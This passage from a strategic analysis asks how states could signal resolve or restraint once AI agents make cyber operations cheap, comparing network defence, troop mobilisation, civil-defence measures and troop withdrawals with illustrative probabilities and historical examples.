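For cyber operations, the equivalent is to keep defending networks well even when a rival seems peaceful. In the earlier example of a false pause, an aggressive state gained 4 when the defender relaxed, and could rebuild its access for 0.5. If the defender stayed alert enough to cut that gain below 0.5, faking a pause would no longer be worthwhile, so a real pause would be easier to believe. Staying alert needs no agreement and reveals no secrets, so it is easier to adopt than most of the other measures.

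### Moving forces instead

If hacking no longer conveys much about a state's intent, states may return to signals that AI agents can't make easy to send, such as mobilising troops or deploying warships. A rival can watch a tank division by satellite, and a state that isn't willing to fight still has good reason not to send one.

These signals carry their own risk of war. In the signaling model, a resolved state that could no longer prove its resolve by hacking might mobilise instead, at a cost of 6. Suppose each mobilisation has a 10% chance of causing a clash that becomes a war. Only resolved states mobilise, and they make up 30% of states, so the overall chance of war is 3%. The chance was zero in Case 1, where hacking was costly and rivals believed the signal, and 22.5% in Case 2, where hacking was cheap and rivals usually didn't believe it.

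So mobilising is more dangerous than a quiet signal that works, but may be less dangerous than a quiet signal that nobody believes. This comparison favours mobilisation because it assumes that the rival gives way, when the rival may mobilise too, as the great powers did in 1914. It also assumes that nobody mobilises as a bluff. If some states do, as in Slantchev's model, every state may run the added risk and still be unsure of the others' resolve.

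The shift may also be smaller than in the model. Hacking was rarely a strong signal of resolve, so most governments that wanted to show they would fight were already using troops, ships and public threats.

Costlier signals aren't always more effective. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) asked whether nuclear states can protect their allies by announcing a commitment or must station nuclear weapons on the allies' soil. They found that formal alliances appeared to deter attacks, but that stationing weapons abroad added no further deterrence. Keeping nuclear weapons ready also creates a risk of accidents. Quek mentions that in 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours while flying them across the United States.

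Quek argues that physical signals such as shelters and evacuations may show resolve with less risk of war than mobilisation, because they don't change who would win. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress for more troops, started a civil defence programme and planned fallout shelters. The response was stronger than the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, had expected, and he said the next day that "only a mad man" would declare war. Nobody can tell how much the shelter plans contributed to his reaction. A rival might also take an evacuation as a sign that an attack was coming.

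A state can also show restraint physically by pulling troops back from a border, which its rival can see. AI agents don't make this easier to fake, and returning the troops would take time that the rival could use to prepare. But the withdrawal leaves an honest state more exposed to attack, including by cheap drones and cyber operations that need no troops at the border.
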